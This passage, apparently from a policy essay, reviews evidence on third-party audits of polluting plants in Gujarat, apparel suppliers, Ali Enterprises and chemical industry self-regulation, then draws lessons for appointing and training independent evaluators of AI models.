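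In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned them. The reform therefore did not work by attracting more honest firms. A firm's record at one plant was a poor guide to its honesty at another where it had different incentives.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the changes depend on one another. A plant that can still choose its auditor will favour a lenient one, even if a central pool pays the fee. An auditor whom nobody checks can invent the readings, even if the fee is generous.

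### What accurate reports did to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

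The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most reason to cut pollution, since the regulator penalised extreme violations far more often. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over. In the deterrence formula, the reform made detection much more likely for every plant, but the chance of a penalty stayed low for those slightly over the limit.

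Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period if the second team began colluding with the auditors.

### More inspections, but of which plants?

Government inspectors also visit these plants. To test whether more visits would help, the same researchers doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

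The regulator found fewer extreme violators through random visits than through visits it chose itself. Without random assignment, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurements would have helped it choose which plants to inspect.

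Random assignment helped with auditors but not with inspections because it took the choice away from different parties. Plants that pick their own auditors have a reason to pick lenient ones, and random assignment prevents this. The regulator, however, was using its discretion to find the worst polluters, so choosing plants at random made its inspections less targeted. Random inspections might help where inspectors take bribes.

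### Nike's suppliers and the limits of monitoring

Clothing and shoe brands have used private audits since the 1990s to check whether suppliers follow their codes of conduct. In *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. They found that monitoring alone seemed to achieve little, even though Nike had put a lot of money and staff into improving conditions. Conditions improved considerably where suppliers also had help with scheduling work and raising quality and efficiency.

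A factory that plans its orders badly may need illegal overtime to ship them on time. An auditor can record the overtime every year without improving the schedule. This fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that many governments break treaties because they lack money or skill. But the study of suppliers that received help was not an experiment, and those suppliers may already have been keener to improve. In *Does Compliance Pay*, Distelhorst and Locke cite several other studies that found major labour and environmental violations persisting at exporters under private codes.

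These studies rely heavily on what auditors write down. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined how auditors affect that record. They used data on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times and counted only violations that auditors were supposed to judge the same way everywhere, such as those involving child labour and fire safety. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

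| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| An auditor on the team has audited the factory before | 4 per cent fewer |
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 8 per cent fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken nine courses, not two | About one more |
| The team has both men and women, not only men | 7 per cent more |

Suppose a new team paid by the buyer would record 6.5 violations at a factory. If the effects simply combine, a supplier-paid team with a returning member would record about 5.7. The counts could differ even if both teams are honest. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they found last time, or come to see things as the managers do.

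The effect of payment is much smaller than the effect of the reforms in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but control over the audit may explain part of the gap. Plants in Gujarat could choose their auditor and negotiate the price. In the supply chains, the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually had less power over the auditor than a Gujarat plant did.

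Nobody repeated these audits to check which teams were right. A lower count of violations could mean that the auditors missed some or that the factory had improved, although the researchers adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The auditing company also assigned its staff mainly by language and availability rather than at random. This makes it less likely that the company sent its most lenient auditors to particular factories, but the evidence is still weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

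### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

A count of violations is also a poor measure of how dangerous a factory is, because these audits count a locked exit and a poorly stocked first-aid kit as one violation each.

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a non-profit organisation's standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some workers, and Short and colleagues call these clear violations of that standard. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, so a stricter audit might not have prevented the fire, but more workers could have escaped if the exits had been open.

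The auditors may have overlooked the locked exits, or the managers may have unlocked them for the visit. Suppliers in Short and colleagues' data had several weeks to prepare for an announced audit. Unannounced audits recorded slightly more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance.

One disaster cannot show how often certificates are wrong. To estimate that, someone would have to send a second team to inspect a random sample of certified factories, as the researchers did with polluting plants in Gujarat. Without such checks, a brand may not learn that a certificate was wrong until after a fire.

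### Responsible Care before and after outside certification

American chemical companies began with a code that required no outside auditor. Their trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt it. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

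King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was. Members improved no faster than non-members after the programme began, and in some models they improved more slowly.

Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were also more likely to join. Von Stein suspected the opposite selection effect in treaties, where the governments that sign would have complied anyway. A heavier polluter had more to gain from membership, because the programme gave it some of the reputation of its cleaner rivals. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", which works only while outsiders cannot easily tell members apart.

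The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully, and the models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. The comparison is still much more informative than the members' record alone, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the study. A member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing.

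The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017. A reader would need to know how much other companies cut theirs before crediting Responsible Care.

Since 2005, Responsible Care has required members to get certification from an outside body. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". But a later study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation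 of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Certification could still have had a small effect, or helped at some plants, but it did not greatly improve the programme overall.

One possible reason is that the code sets out management practices, so a certifier could correctly confirm that a company has a pollution-reduction plan even if the plan reduces pollution very little. The companies may also have hired their own certifiers. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Neither study of certification tested these explanations.

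### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

The American nuclear industry has a more encouraging record. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also checks its own members, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the institute could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

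The institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited competition among those members, so a careful company stood to lose less business to a careless one. The institute's success is therefore only partly due to the regulator. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups.

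Clothing and electronics suppliers seem to respond to outside pressure too. In a study of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more where suppliers faced a greater risk of public exposure and where their buyers were more sensitive to it. Suppliers also improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme was cooperative, especially when both were true. This is consistent with the findings on Nike, since a cooperative auditor may help a supplier fix a problem as well as record it. But the auditors most familiar with a factory recorded fewer violations there, so a programme meant to provide both help and accurate reports might do better to give these jobs to different people.

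### What carries over to AI companies

The Gujarat lesson about hiring auditors applies fairly directly to AI. California's SB 53 leaves the role of outside assessors largely to the developer. If the developer also picks the assessor, pays them and decides whether to renew their contract, the assessor has the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors had. Anthropic weakens this incentive somewhat by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. But if the company draws up the list of candidates, this approval gives less protection than assigning reviewers independently would.

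A central pool would go further. Developers could pay a fixed fee into it, and a public body could use the money to appoint evaluators. Assigning evaluators by lottery would add less than it did in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Duflo and colleagues note that a few large auditors may guard their reputations more carefully, but that this has not kept American financial reporting reliable without government oversight.

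Rotating AI evaluators frequently is probably less useful than appointing them independently. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, and returning auditors in the supply chains recorded only 4 per cent fewer violations. An AI evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. Evaluators embedded in a company, as at Anthropic, can learn much that a visitor would miss. They may also grow close to the people they evaluate, which is a good reason for someone else to check a sample of their work.

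Auditor training could matter even more for AI than for factories. In both fields, a poor audit can make a company look better than it is. An unskilled factory auditor may miss a violation, while an unskilled AI evaluator may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that the model has and then report that the model is safe.

A company can save an exact copy of an AI model for a second team to test, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. But it is harder to agree on what to measure in an AI model. The engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same method as the auditors and compared the results with a legal limit in fixed units. The two outside evaluations of GPT-5.3-Codex gave conflicting impressions of its autonomy, but they could both be right because the evaluators ran different tests. A second evaluation would therefore check the first evaluator's honesty only if both evaluators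 used the same tests and had the same access to the model.

Better audits would also change little if nobody acted on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The European Commission has a comparable power to order an AI company's model off the market. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report, so an evaluator working under it would be closer to the position of Responsible Care in its early years.

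The 2018 finding about inspections depends more on there being many plants. California or the European Commission could afford to examine every leading AI developer, so they would have less need to choose between companies. They would still have to choose which models and internal uses to examine, and to choose well they would need to learn about incidents that the companies had not made public.
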